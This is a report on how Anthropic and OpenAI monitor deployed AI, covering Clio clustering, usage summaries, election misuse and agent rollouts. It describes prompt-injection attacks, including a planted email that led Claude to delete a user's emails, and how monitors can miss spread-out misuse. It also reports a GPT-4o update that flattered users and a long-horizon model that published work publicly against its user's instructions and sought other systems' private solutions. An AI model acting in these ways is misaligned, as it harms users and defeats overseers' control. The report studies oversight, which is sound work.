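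Clio also suits computer use less well than ordinary chat, because its two-sentence summaries have to cover every step of a long task. "The user asked for help posting product listings" could describe an honest seller or a spammer. To tell them apart, an analyst would want to know how many listings the user posted, how similar they were and whether the user kept changing accounts. Much of that is visible only in one user's activity over time.

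### How hierarchical summarization works

Sumers and colleagues designed hierarchical summarization to provide that view. A model first summarises each interaction (one prompt and Claude's reply). With computer use, an interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model reduces it to a few hundred tokens of text with a fixed structure, recording what the user wanted, any real-world effects and details such as the language. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret to make it harder for users to attack the summariser.

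Next, the model reads many of these summaries together, usually all from the same user. Suppose a user has 400 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. The originals total 40 million tokens, far too many for the model to read at once. If each summary is 300 tokens long, the summaries total only 120,000 tokens, which the model can read together. The model then writes a report that divides the user's activity into types and analyses the possible harms. The report cites representative interactions so that a person can check its conclusions against the originals.

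The model also assigns a harm tier to either a single interaction or a user's whole pattern of activity, and staff use the result to decide what to review. Its instructions define the tiers and give examples of harmful behaviour for each. It must also flag clearly harmful activity that the instructions do not describe.

Finally, a member of Anthropic's Safeguards team reads the report. If the reviewer agrees that it suggests a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. They need the random sample because the model chose the citations and could have picked the user's few worst requests, giving a false picture of the rest. If the prompts confirm the violation, the team can warn or ban the user.

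Clio looks for similar conversations among many users, while hierarchical summarization usually follows one user through many interactions. Some invented examples show why Anthropic might want both:

| Illustrative misuse | Clio | Hierarchical summarization |
|---|---|---|
| One account posts 300 spam adverts | May mix them with thousands of honest listings | Can show the repetition in one report |
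| 300 accounts each post one similar advert | May group the adverts, so staff can spot the link | May produce 300 reports that each look harmless |
| One account makes a single dangerous request | Will probably put it in a large cluster about something else | Can flag it through the harm tier |

Staff could combine summaries from several accounts into one report, but they would first need a reason to think the accounts were connected. Clio can supply that reason, as it did with the search-engine spam network.

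A usage report normally describes one user's activity. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original conversations, and only its Safeguards team uses the method.

### How accurate the summaries were

The method depends on the first set of summaries because the model that writes the report is not given the original interactions. Members of the Safeguards team therefore compared summaries with the interactions they described, which came from both internal tests and real use. They asked whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and whether it was complete (included everything important), answering each question "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No".

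Raters answered "Yes" or "Mostly" for accuracy on 96% of the summaries, and Sumers and colleagues treated either answer as accurate enough to judge harm. The raters found 98% of the summaries sufficiently complete. These are good results for such long and varied material, but the figures include summaries with minor faults, and Sumers and colleagues describe the sample only as "diversified".

An error rate of 4% would put about 12 unreliable summaries into a report on 300 interactions. If the errors were scattered, they would probably do little damage, since the other 288 summaries would still show the general pattern. Repeated errors would be more serious, and they could occur because the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet both operated the computers and wrote the summaries. If it misread a certain kind of screen during a task, it might misread the same screen when summarising the task, and every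 summary of that activity could contain the same mistake.

The figures do not cover the reports on users, whose quality is harder to measure because they involve broader judgements. Sumers and colleagues call these reports "highly reliable indicators" of how people were using the tool but give no number. They did measure the precision and recall of the harm tiers, and used the results to improve the summariser's instructions. Precision is the share of flagged users who had broken the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breakers whom the system flagged. If 20 users broke the rules and the system flagged 30, including 15 of those 20, precision would be 50% and recall 75%.

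Anthropic has not published figures for precision or recall. Low precision would mean that staff spent much of their time reading innocent users' prompts, and low recall would undermine the company's conclusion that there was little misuse.

Recall is also difficult to measure with the procedure that Sumers and colleagues describe. Reviewers read the report first and opened the original prompts if they agreed that the report suggested a violation. If a report left out the harmful part of a user's activity, the reviewer would have had little reason to look further and might have recorded the user as harmless, so the miss would not have been counted. A better test would have reviewers read the original prompts of randomly chosen users without seeing the reports. That would be expensive and would expose more private material, and if misuse was rare, the sample would have to be very large.

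### What the reports found

Sumers and colleagues give one example of the system going beyond its instructions. It flagged attempts to buy explosive components and precursors (chemicals that can be made into explosives), which the written list of harms did not explicitly cover. This is the closest thing to an unknown unknown in Anthropic's published material on the launch.

This is not a very strong case, because explosives are an obvious danger and reviewers would have immediately recognised the attempts as worrying. The new element was that Claude might do the shopping by operating a browser. The model card's four risks do not include this. The testers may not have considered it, or they may have thought other risks more important.

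It is also unclear who made the attempts. Elsewhere in the post, Sumers and colleagues write that, apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful real use they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Most people would consider an attempt to buy bomb ingredients worse than spam, so the buyers may have been testers. Alternatively, reviewers may have decided that the purchases had an innocent purpose, or Claude may have refused and the team may have ranked only harm that occurred. The example shows that a model can flag something missing from its list, but not that a member of the public was trying to use Claude to obtain explosives.

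The advertising spam is better evidence of real misuse, but Anthropic had expected it. The launch announcement mentioned spam, and the testers had warned about distributing content in bulk. Only the location may have been a surprise, because the adverts appeared on marketplaces and Anthropic had paid particular attention to social media before the election. Detection rules written only for social media posts could have missed the adverts, although Sumers and colleagues do not say that this happened.

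They use a click farm as an example to explain why the method is needed, but do not report finding one. They also do not say whether the spam was visible only across many interactions or an ordinary classifier would have caught it too, so it is difficult to tell how much the second stage added.

The February 2025 post concluded that the existing protections were largely effective and that Claude regularly refused to break the rules. The low level of misuse is plausible because the tool was slow, only developers could use it, and it had launched only four months earlier. But the conclusion relies on the same system whose recall Anthropic has not disclosed, and which would have had difficulty detecting an operation spread thinly over many accounts.

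### What changed after the launch

The clearest effects were on individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues credit Clio with helping the team act against users who broke the rules, and Sumers and colleagues write that their method let staff respond to abuse with warnings or bans. Neither group gives a number, and it is unclear whether the two methods led to the same accounts or whether a classifier had already flagged them.

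Tamkin and colleagues also say that Anthropic used the Clio results to refine its safeguards. This is the only improvement after the launch that Anthropic expressly credits to clustering. They do not say what changed, and it could have been a new classifier, a different system prompt or a small adjustment to an existing filter. Sumers and colleagues write that their monitoring helps the company decide where it needs classifiers, but they do not name any classifier built as a result.

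The evidence on enforcement thresholds, the points at which the company takes action, is more ambiguous. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) reports that "initial work on computer use functionality" led to stricter thresholds and to the use of hierarchical summarization. The surrounding text describes risks that staff considered when they examined the feature, such as fraud through banking software, phishing and targeted influence operations. This suggests that Anthropic tightened the thresholds in response to risks it anticipated. Anthropic does not give the old or new thresholds, say when it changed them, or attribute the change to anything it saw in users' activity.

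In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues were already extending the monitoring method, hierarchical summarization, to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They thought it could help specialists understand threats in these areas that remained uncertain. By August, Anthropic listed harmful cyber activity and computer use as areas where it used the technique.

None of these accounts describes a change in the availability of computer use because of monitoring. Anthropic does not report withdrawing the feature, restricting it to fewer developers or delaying a wider release because of findings from Clio or the usage reports. Nor does it report expanding access because the findings were reassuring. Before the public began using the feature, Anthropic had decided to release it as a beta, limit it to developers and steer Claude away from certain websites.

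## The 2024 US election

Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about US politics before the general election of 5 November 2024, looking for harms it had not anticipated. It published the results on 12 December, split between the Clio paper and *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), a review of its election work that year. Most people who discussed the election with Claude wanted an explanation or analysis. Staff also found users who had broken the rules, mostly by producing ordinary campaign material, but neither document describes a type of harm that Anthropic had not already prohibited.

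### How much election use there was

Anthropic published several percentages, and they are shares of different things.

| Published figure | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5% | All use of Claude.ai and the API, including API access through other companies | Not stated, apparently the whole year |
| Just over 1% | The same total | The weeks before the US election |
| Less than 1% | Conversations on Claude.ai | Not stated |
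| About two-thirds | Election-related conversations | 2–8 November |

Anthropic also used Clio to graph election-related conversations "in the US" on the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. These conversations increased noticeably in the week of the vote.

The total of just over 1% seems to conflict with the figure of less than 1% for Claude.ai. The most likely explanation is that the Claude.ai figure covers a longer period. If both cover the weeks before the vote, elections must have made up a larger share of API traffic than of Claude.ai traffic. For example, if Claude.ai supplied half of all use and 0.8% of that half concerned elections, 1.4% of API use would have to concern elections for the total to reach 1.1%. Anthropic's published findings about what people asked come only from Claude.ai, so in that case they would leave out the API traffic, where elections came up more often.

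Clustering probably did not produce the figures for all products. It shows what people wanted from Claude but does not measure how many of them discussed the election. Tamkin and colleagues describe running Clio on Claude.ai and on part of the traffic from Anthropic's own API, but the totals also include access through other companies. Even the graph can be made just by counting the screener's yes-or-no answers by date.

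If Anthropic did use the screener for the Claude.ai count, the published share limits how often the screener can have selected unrelated conversations by mistake. An error rate of 1% would have produced a share of 1% even if nobody had mentioned politics, and Anthropic reports less than that. A smaller error rate could still distort the count. With a true share of 0.5% and an error rate of 0.3%, the reported share would be about 0.8%, and more than a third of the selected conversations would have nothing to do with politics.

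These percentages measure interest in the election, not misuse. A propaganda operation could use only a few hundred conversations, without noticeably changing the percentages. Anthropic does not publish the total number of conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how many people "less than 1%" represents.

### What people asked for

In about two-thirds of election-related conversations in the week of 2–8 November, users asked Claude to explain or analyse political systems, policies, current events or data such as voting patterns. Smaller numbers of conversations were requests for translations of election information or for teaching material about democracy. Tamkin and colleagues name two harmless clusters from the safety runs. One covered explanations of the American political system. The other was titled "Assist with academic data analysis and research". That title doesn't mention politics,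 which may be because the screener was instructed to accept even a loose connection.

That week covered election day and the three days on either side, so some of the questions about voting patterns may have been about results that were already in. The two-thirds figure describes reasonably well what people were curious about, but it is weak evidence of how they used Claude before voting ended.

Anthropic says much less about the remaining third, which includes translation and teaching. On Claude.ai, a "small proportion" of election-related conversations broke the rules, mainly through political campaigning, but the company gives no percentage.

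### Whether Clio found anything new

Before the vote, Tamkin and colleagues were concerned about mass-produced misleading content, disinformation aimed at particular groups of voters, and people impersonating candidates or election officials. They also wanted to find harms they had not thought of. Some clusters looked suspicious enough for staff to investigate further. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic later removed involved general campaigning, such as generating campaign material.

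Anthropic's rules had banned campaigning since at least February. Four weeks before the vote, *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) repeated that users could not promote a candidate, party or issue, or ask for votes or donations. The same rules banned election misinformation, attacks on voting machines and attempts to obstruct the count. Anthropic had extended them in May to cover influence campaigns, voter targeting and impersonation. Before the autumn began, the company had therefore prohibited every specific danger that Tamkin and colleagues name. It had also prohibited the misleading fundraising emails described in the December web post's example title, which may not have come from the election run.

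"Most" allows for other cases that Anthropic did not describe. But in February the company had promised to report surprises openly, and Tamkin and colleagues presented the election as an example of monitoring for unknown unknowns. A new kind of election abuse would have been their best evidence that such monitoring works. They reported none, which suggests that Clio found none on Claude.ai, or at least none that staff recognised and felt free to publish.

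Evidence is also missing that Clio found a familiar abuse before other methods did, which would still have counted as early warning. A ban on campaign material is fairly easy to turn into a classifier, and Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024), published in June, describes a specially trained version of Claude that checked prompts and replies against the rules in real time. Anthropic retrained this system when the rules changed. Neither of the December documents states whether this system had already flagged the campaigners whom staff found through Clio.

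### When the monitoring began

Staff can use a warning to improve safeguards only if it arrives early enough. Tamkin and colleagues write that they monitored for unknown risks "in the months preceding" the election. In its review, Anthropic says it first applied Clio to elections when it analyzed usage around the US election, but it describes only the election week and, in the graph, the weeks before it.

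These accounts are compatible if the company ran Clio more than once, first to search for harm and later to describe how people had used Claude. But the review does not mention earlier safety runs, and Tamkin and colleagues do not say when theirs took place.

Clio used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 20 June 2024 to name its clusters, so the published system cannot be older than that. It was working by late September, when Anthropic found the search-engine spam network. On 8 October the company listed its methods against election misuse, including automated enforcement with human audits, checks on how API customers used Claude, and cooperation with Amazon and Google. It also mentioned improved tools for detecting coordinated behaviour. These may have included Clio, which was still secret and was not named.

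The first election run could therefore have happened any time from late June to the last weeks of the campaign. If it happened in July, Anthropic would have had time to build and test a new classifier for anything it found, but by late October it could have done little more than act against accounts and adjust Claude's instructions.

### The enforcement total

Anthropic reports taking about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the preceding year. These included warnings and, in some cases, bans for people who had repeatedly broken the rules. The figure counts actions, so a user who received a warning and later a ban may appear twice.

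The total covers every method of detection and every election that year. India, South Africa, Mexico, the European Union, the United Kingdom and France had all voted by early July, before Anthropic first used Clio for an election, so any action connected with those votes must have come from another source. Anthropic does not say how many cases Clio found, so Clio may have supplied most of the leads for the US election or almost none.

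A low total is hard to interpret because Anthropic would report one whether there was little misuse or its systems had missed most of it. Anthropic gives two reasons to expect limited harm from Claude. People talk to it individually, whereas a social media feed can spread one post to thousands, and in 2024 it could produce only text, not fake images or recordings. However, someone could still write false posts with Claude and publish them elsewhere.

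### The notice about Claude's knowledge cutoff

Anthropic's review describes one product change as a response to an election. President Macron called a snap parliamentary election in France on 9 June 2024, but Claude's training data ended in April, so it could not give accurate information about the new timetable. Anthropic made this end date, known as the knowledge cutoff, clearer in the system prompt and in the election banner that users saw on Claude.ai.

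This was a deployment decision, because it changed the product for ordinary users. But Clio cannot have prompted it if Anthropic first used the tool for the US election, because the French voted earlier, on 30 June and 7 July.

The idea of a notice also predated the French election. On 6 June, three days before Macron's announcement, Anthropic reported that it had already added the cutoff to Claude's system prompt. Outside experts had tested the model with ordinary questions, such as which forms of voter identification Ohio accepts. An earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated answers about registration and voting requirements. Based on the experts' work, Anthropic planned about ten changes, including longer answers to sensitive questions and references to official sources.

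Anthropic then had a language model write more than 700 similar questions about elections in the European Union. Staff checked a random 64 and found that 89% were relevant extensions of the experts' work. The company used the full set to compare versions of Claude with and without the new instruction, and reported a 47.2% improvement in how the model referred to its cutoff.

The French election therefore probably led Anthropic to improve or extend an existing notice. To show the effect, Anthropic's review compares an answer from Claude Opus before the change with one from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet after it. Because the answers came from different models, the new instructions may not explain all of the difference.

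Clio might well have missed this fault even if Anthropic had been using it in June. A summary of the user's request would show that somebody had asked about the French election, but not that Claude's answer was out of date. Analysts could have used Clio to assess the quality of the answers, but Claude 3 Haiku, which wrote the summaries, also had a knowledge cutoff and might not have recognized the error. Tamkin and colleagues list recent news among the things a summary may miss.

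### How OpenAI found election networks

OpenAI published much more about individual cases. Its *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) reports that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year, four of which had produced some election-related content.

| Network | Election content | When OpenAI acted | How OpenAI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
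| Zero Zeno, run by an Israeli company | Comments about India's election | May | Not stated |
| A2Z, of US origin | Comments about European elections and US politics | June | Internal investigation |
| Accounts in Rwanda | Posts supporting the Rwandan Patriotic Front | July | Research by Clemson University |
| STORM-2035, of Iranian origin | Articles and comments about the US election | August | A public report by Microsoft |

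OpenAI stopped the activity aimed at India less than 24 hours after it began in early May, but the network behind it was older. In February and March, outside researchers had described the network attacking the UN relief agency for Palestinians and posting about Islamists in Canada. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), published that month, identifies the operator as STOIC, a political campaign management firm.

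OpenAI does not say how it found the accounts. If its investigators were already watching them because of the earlier research, they only had to notice that the subject had changed, which is much easier than discovering an unknown network. The delay of less than a day applies only to the operation's Indian campaign.

OpenAI's data was very useful in investigating one operation around the US election, but the lead came from another company. In August, Microsoft exposed a group of websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation. OpenAI used the report to find ChatGPT accounts that were writing articles for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. The same accounts wrote comments for more than a dozen fake people on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI was the first to connect the websites with the social media accounts, and Meta then linked the Instagram account to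 an older Iranian campaign.

Seven of the 11 case studies in OpenAI's October report, which also cover hacking and spam, began with a tip or something outsiders had published. The other four began with internal investigations. OpenAI writes that new AI tools had shortened some steps of its analysis from days to minutes, but it does not attribute any discovery to grouping conversations by meaning. It usually uses "cluster" to mean a set of accounts that investigators have connected.

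The Rwandan network would have been a good candidate for clustering. Its operators generated large batches of short posts praising the same party, and at least thousands of these appeared on X. OpenAI points out that one short message can be phrased in only so many ways, so the variations start to look alike. Requests for such posts should therefore have similar summaries and end up close together. However, researchers at Clemson noticed the campaign from the posts themselves. After OpenAI banned the first accounts, it found and banned new ones producing similar material.

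A2Z is a better example of what a developer can achieve alone. OpenAI's investigators found the network before anyone had publicly reported it. It mainly praised Azerbaijan, but it also commented on French politics before the European Parliament elections. Its operators used OpenAI's models to invent people, analyse posts and draft replies, among other tasks. After OpenAI cut off their access in early June, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting and stayed inactive throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France, though some resumed in late August.

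A2Z used OpenAI's API, and Anthropic published no election findings from its own API. A similar operation could therefore have used Claude without appearing in Anthropic's published results.

None of the four networks attracted a large audience. OpenAI placed them all in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. The case with the greatest reach in the October report was a hoax. In June, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credit. Posts about it spread widely, but OpenAI concluded that its models could not have produced the message. Somebody had apparently written it by hand, so even perfect monitoring of ChatGPT would not have detected the hoax being created.

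OpenAI responded to the election networks by banning accounts and sharing information with other companies. It does not report changing ChatGPT because of them. Its best-known figure from the US election is an estimate that, in the month before election day, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and three others under its restriction on images of real politicians. Many of these requests may have been jokes. The figure counts blocked requests, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic's 100 enforcement actions, and it does not measure how quickly either company discovered a new threat.

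### Lawful political speech

One objection to searching for election misuse is that it exposes lawful political speech to review. The election screener was broad, and authorised staff can trace the results of a safety run to individual accounts. A student's questions about abortion law or a draft letter to a senator could be grouped with suspicious conversations in a cluster that staff examine. People who know this may avoid discussing politics with Claude, even if nobody ever opens their conversations.

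Anthropic's results partly support this objection. Most of the election activity it removed was campaigning, which is legal and which many people would consider a normal use of a writing tool. The company is entitled to set rules for its service, but it justified a broad search by the need to find unknown dangers, and the search mainly helped it enforce a ban on ordinary political work.

In reply, Anthropic says that it limits who can read flagged conversations, keeps only the data Clio needs, limits how long it keeps them, and leaves enforcement decisions to people, not to Clio. It also argues that Clio can protect users from false accusations, since it used the tool to discover that classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their own CVs.

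While developing Clio, Tamkin and colleagues also consulted civil society organisations and experts in privacy, safety and civil liberties. In response, they expanded their tests in different languages and explained the privacy protections more clearly. They also discussed whether governments might seek access to the data, which is a concern when the data include political opinions.

These measures protect users from wrongful bans better than from having their conversations read. Staff have to open a conversation to check whether a suspicious user has broken the rules, and the objection is to that access. The changes that followed the consultation concern Clio as a whole, and Tamkin and colleagues do not say whether anyone discussed the election screener. Anthropic also presents its openness about Clio as a reason for trust, but it disclosed the system five weeks after the vote, too late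 for users to consider it during the campaign. It could answer part of the objection by publishing how many political conversations its staff opened and how many of those broke the rules.

Another of the company's assurances is hard to reconcile with its graph. Tamkin and colleagues write in their discussion of potential misuse that Clio "does not support analysis based on geography", yet the graph's caption describes conversations "in the US". The caption may be loosely worded. The screening question was about US politics, so the graph could show conversations about the United States from users anywhere.

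Alternatively, Anthropic may have selected American users before it passed their conversations to Clio. The statement about Clio would then be technically correct but would offer those users little protection, because staff could still single out one country's political conversations for analysis. Anthropic does not explain how it made the selection.

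## Agent launches in 2025 and 2026

In October 2024, only developers could try computer use. Over the next two years, Anthropic and OpenAI gave ordinary subscribers similar abilities through agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to act for a person. Both companies started with small groups of users and promised to learn from them before giving more people access.

A gradual release gives monitoring a good chance to affect a decision, because at every stage the developer has to decide again whether to expand and has some real use to examine. But when Anthropic and OpenAI explained such decisions, they cited tests, user feedback and monitored sessions, not clusters.

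### The Claude for Chrome pilot

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic offered a Claude extension for the Chrome browser to 1,000 subscribers on Max, one of its more expensive plans. The extension could see the page a person was viewing, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's staff had used early versions to schedule meetings, draft emails and handle expense reports.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* is mainly about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document to make an AI system act against its user's wishes. In one test, Claude deleted a user's emails while working through their inbox. It was following an email, apparently from the user's employer, which claimed that security required deleting messages and that Claude needed no further confirmation.

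In 2024, testers worried mostly about users who would break the rules, for example by sending spam. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and has made an innocent request. If Clio summarised the conversation by what the user wanted, it would record something like "reply to emails" and group the conversation with thousands of ordinary requests. To find the attack, analysts would have to cluster the answers to another question, such as whether Claude did anything the user had not asked for.

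Anthropic's testers tried 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's protections and 11.2% with them, which was lower than the rate for the older computer-use tool. Testers also tried four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields. The new protections reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero.

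Willison (2025), who had examined computer use on its launch day, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". An attacker can try more than once, which makes the figure worse than it looks. If every attempt had the same chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is

$$
1-(1-0.112)^{10}\approx 0.70 .
$$

The testers used an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks for permission less often. People who kept the normal settings had to approve risky actions such as purchases, which gave them some further protection.

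Anthropic went ahead with the pilot, arguing that tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears on them. It considered the work urgent because other developers were already releasing browser agents. It promised to use the pilot to find attacks that its tests had missed, improve its classifiers and models, and expand access as its safeguards improved. Anthropic also set limits on deployment before the pilot began. It blocked Claude from several categories of sites, including financial services, and asked people with safety-critical computer systems not to take part.

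### How access to the extension grew

Anthropic expanded the extension in five steps, and it usually gave Claude more to do at the same time.

| Date | Who could use it | New abilities included |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading, clicking and navigating |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user changes tabs |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Working across several tabs |
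| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and carrying out an approved plan without asking again |
| 18 December 2025 | Subscribers to every paid plan | Repeating a task that the user has recorded |
| August 2026 | General release on paid plans | Acting without approval if a classifier considers the action safe |

The first expansion came after only three weeks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list the new features but no findings from the first 1,000 users. Three weeks may have been long enough to discover common problems, but rare ones could have gone unnoticed. If one user in 10,000 met a malicious instruction in any given week, 1,000 users would have an average of 0.3 encounters in three weeks, and the most likely number would be zero. Staff could not have concluded from zero encounters that a group of 10,000 would be safe.

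The new abilities also made earlier observations a poorer guide to later risks. A person watching Claude fill in a form may notice if it does something odd, but a scheduled task can run while nobody is watching.

Anthropic cited its progress against prompt injection as the reason for the November expansion. It had tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 4 with the older safeguards and 1.4% against the new Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Anthropic said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

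Most of this improvement came from the safeguards. The rate fell from 10.7% to 2.0% when testers kept Sonnet 4 and changed only the safeguards, and to 7.6% when they changed only the model. The safeguards included the classifiers that the pilot was supposed to improve, so the first users may well have helped. But Anthropic attributed its progress to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and attacks by human experts, and did not mention learning anything from the pilot's users.

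Before the general release, Anthropic retired its original test because none of its attacks succeeded against the newest models, and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that these succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The rate reported with the November expansion was 1.4%. The two tests used different settings, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the earlier test made the extension look safer against a skilled attacker than it was.

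With the 2026 safeguards, no attack in the new test succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in situations Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic gave these results and the safeguards as its reasons for the release.

Monitoring contributed to those defences. Anthropic trains its models and safeguards on a library of prompt injection attacks, and it names "real-world monitoring" as one source of them, along with automated attackers and outside testers. It does not say how many attacks came from monitoring or how staff found them. Anthropic adds an attack when it succeeds against a current model, so staff probably worked from individual examples. A classifier that flags suspicious web content could supply these without clustering.

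None of these announcements describes an attack on a pilot user or a rollout stage that Anthropic postponed because of what it saw. Outsiders therefore know how quickly the pilot grew but not what Anthropic learned from the first 1,000 users.

### OpenAI's Operator and its successor

OpenAI had made a similar promise seven months before the Chrome pilot, when it released a preview of Operator, an agent that carried out tasks in a browser, to a limited group of users on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) says the company advised outside testers not to attempt tasks that could cause real harm, so they might have missed the worst cases. The limited release was meant to compensate by allowing "close monitoring of real-world usage" before more people got access.

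In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with other tools and reached more users. The sections of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on prompt injection, mistakes and harmful requests describe tests, but not what staff had seen Operator's users do.

Not all the test results supported expansion. In one test, attackers tried to make the agent fetch private information and send it out. ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the more recent version of Operator. OpenAI noted that this test covered only the model, not the filters and confirmation requests that also protect users.

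### What clusters showed about agents in use

On 18 February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reports findings about how people use agents. The analysis used what Anthropic calls "our privacy-preserving tool". The paper doesn't name Clio, but the method is very similar to Clio's. Claude assessed individual actions, and the researchers grouped similar actions into clusters, leaving out clusters with too few actions or customers.

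The researchers used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API and data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where they could follow whole sessions. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending an email. The researchers published the API clusters, whereas in 2024 Tamkin and colleagues withheld all results from API traffic, including the run on computer use.

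Claude scored every tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to act. The researchers averaged the scores for each cluster. Most actions were low-risk, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. The higher-risk clusters included one about hiding code in software to steal access keys, which averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, and others about patients' medical records and automatic cryptocurrency trading.

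A safety team would want to investigate a cluster about stealing access keys. Anthropic believes many of these actions were security tests, but privacy rules prevented its researchers from opening the underlying records to check, so they could not tell whether anyone was in danger.

The overall figures are more reassuring. About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved was probably below 73%.

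Averages can also hide serious cases. If a cluster contains 99 actions with a risk score of 1 and one with a score of 10, its average is 1.09, so nobody looking for dangerous clusters would notice it.

The greater difficulty is that Anthropic cannot reliably connect separate API requests that belong to the same task, so the researchers had to judge each action only from the context that came with it. They could recognise an agent sending a suspicious email but could not reconstruct a harmful plan spread over fifty individually harmless requests. Click farms pose the same problem, and clustering similar actions does not solve it if the steps of the plan are all different.

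In Claude Code, where whole sessions were available, the researchers measured how long the agent worked before it stopped. The typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

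The agent's longest stretches of work grew steadily, rather than jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model. This may be partly because people came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks. If so, a few weeks of extra monitoring after a launch would be too short to catch the change.

The evidence for this comes from only one product, Claude Code, whose users were also changing. Their number doubled between January and mid-February.

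The study, which used data from late 2025 and early 2026, was research rather than an early warning. Anthropic does not report that it led to action against an account or a change to any product. The company expects riskier and more independent uses to become common, and it recommends that developers invest in monitoring after release. Anthropic also examined ordinary use in a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which looked at whether people without programming experience could direct the agent through complex work.

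### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a chat model rather than an agent, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model flatter its users. About three days after the rollout began on 24 April, staff concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that there was a problem. They began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

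The update combined several changes, including new uses of customer feedback and of ChatGPT's memory. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in trusting favourable figures over the expert testers' vague doubts.

After the release, users complained publicly. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT praised the hunger of a person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. OpenAI does not say whether such complaints, private feedback or usage data first convinced staff that there was a problem.

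OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback when developing the update. A person who gives an answer a thumbs-up cannot know how months of such answers will affect them.

The speed of the reversal is probably weak evidence of how fast a developer can detect misuse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the update could affect the tone of any conversation, so many people encountered the problem at once. A fraud scheme run from ten accounts would be much harder to detect, and its operators would try to hide it.

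Clustering people's requests would have missed both the flattery and Claude's outdated answers about the French election, but it might have helped indirectly before the release. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Regular clustering is good at showing such changes. If managers had known how common these conversations had become, they might have taken the testers' doubts about the model's manner more seriously.

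OpenAI promised that problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality could block later launches, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the measured results looked good. The company also said it would test for flattery, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice a difference.

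### OpenAI pauses a long-horizon model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily stopped internal use of a new model built to work for very long periods without help. The model had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that during limited, monitored internal use, the model did things that the existing release tests had not revealed.

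Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During one internal evaluation, it published its work on a public website, although the user had told it to share the results only within the company. OpenAI quickly removed the post, but other people had already seen the method and begun to use it. In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

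OpenAI learned from the second case why checking individual actions was not enough. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence did not, as with the click farm, but this time the model itself had gone beyond its instructions.

OpenAI paused internal use and made several changes:

- Staff turned the incidents into new tests. OpenAI found that when the model did better on them, it also behaved more safely in real use.
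- They trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it tended to forget them during long tasks.
- They built a monitor that follows the entire sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
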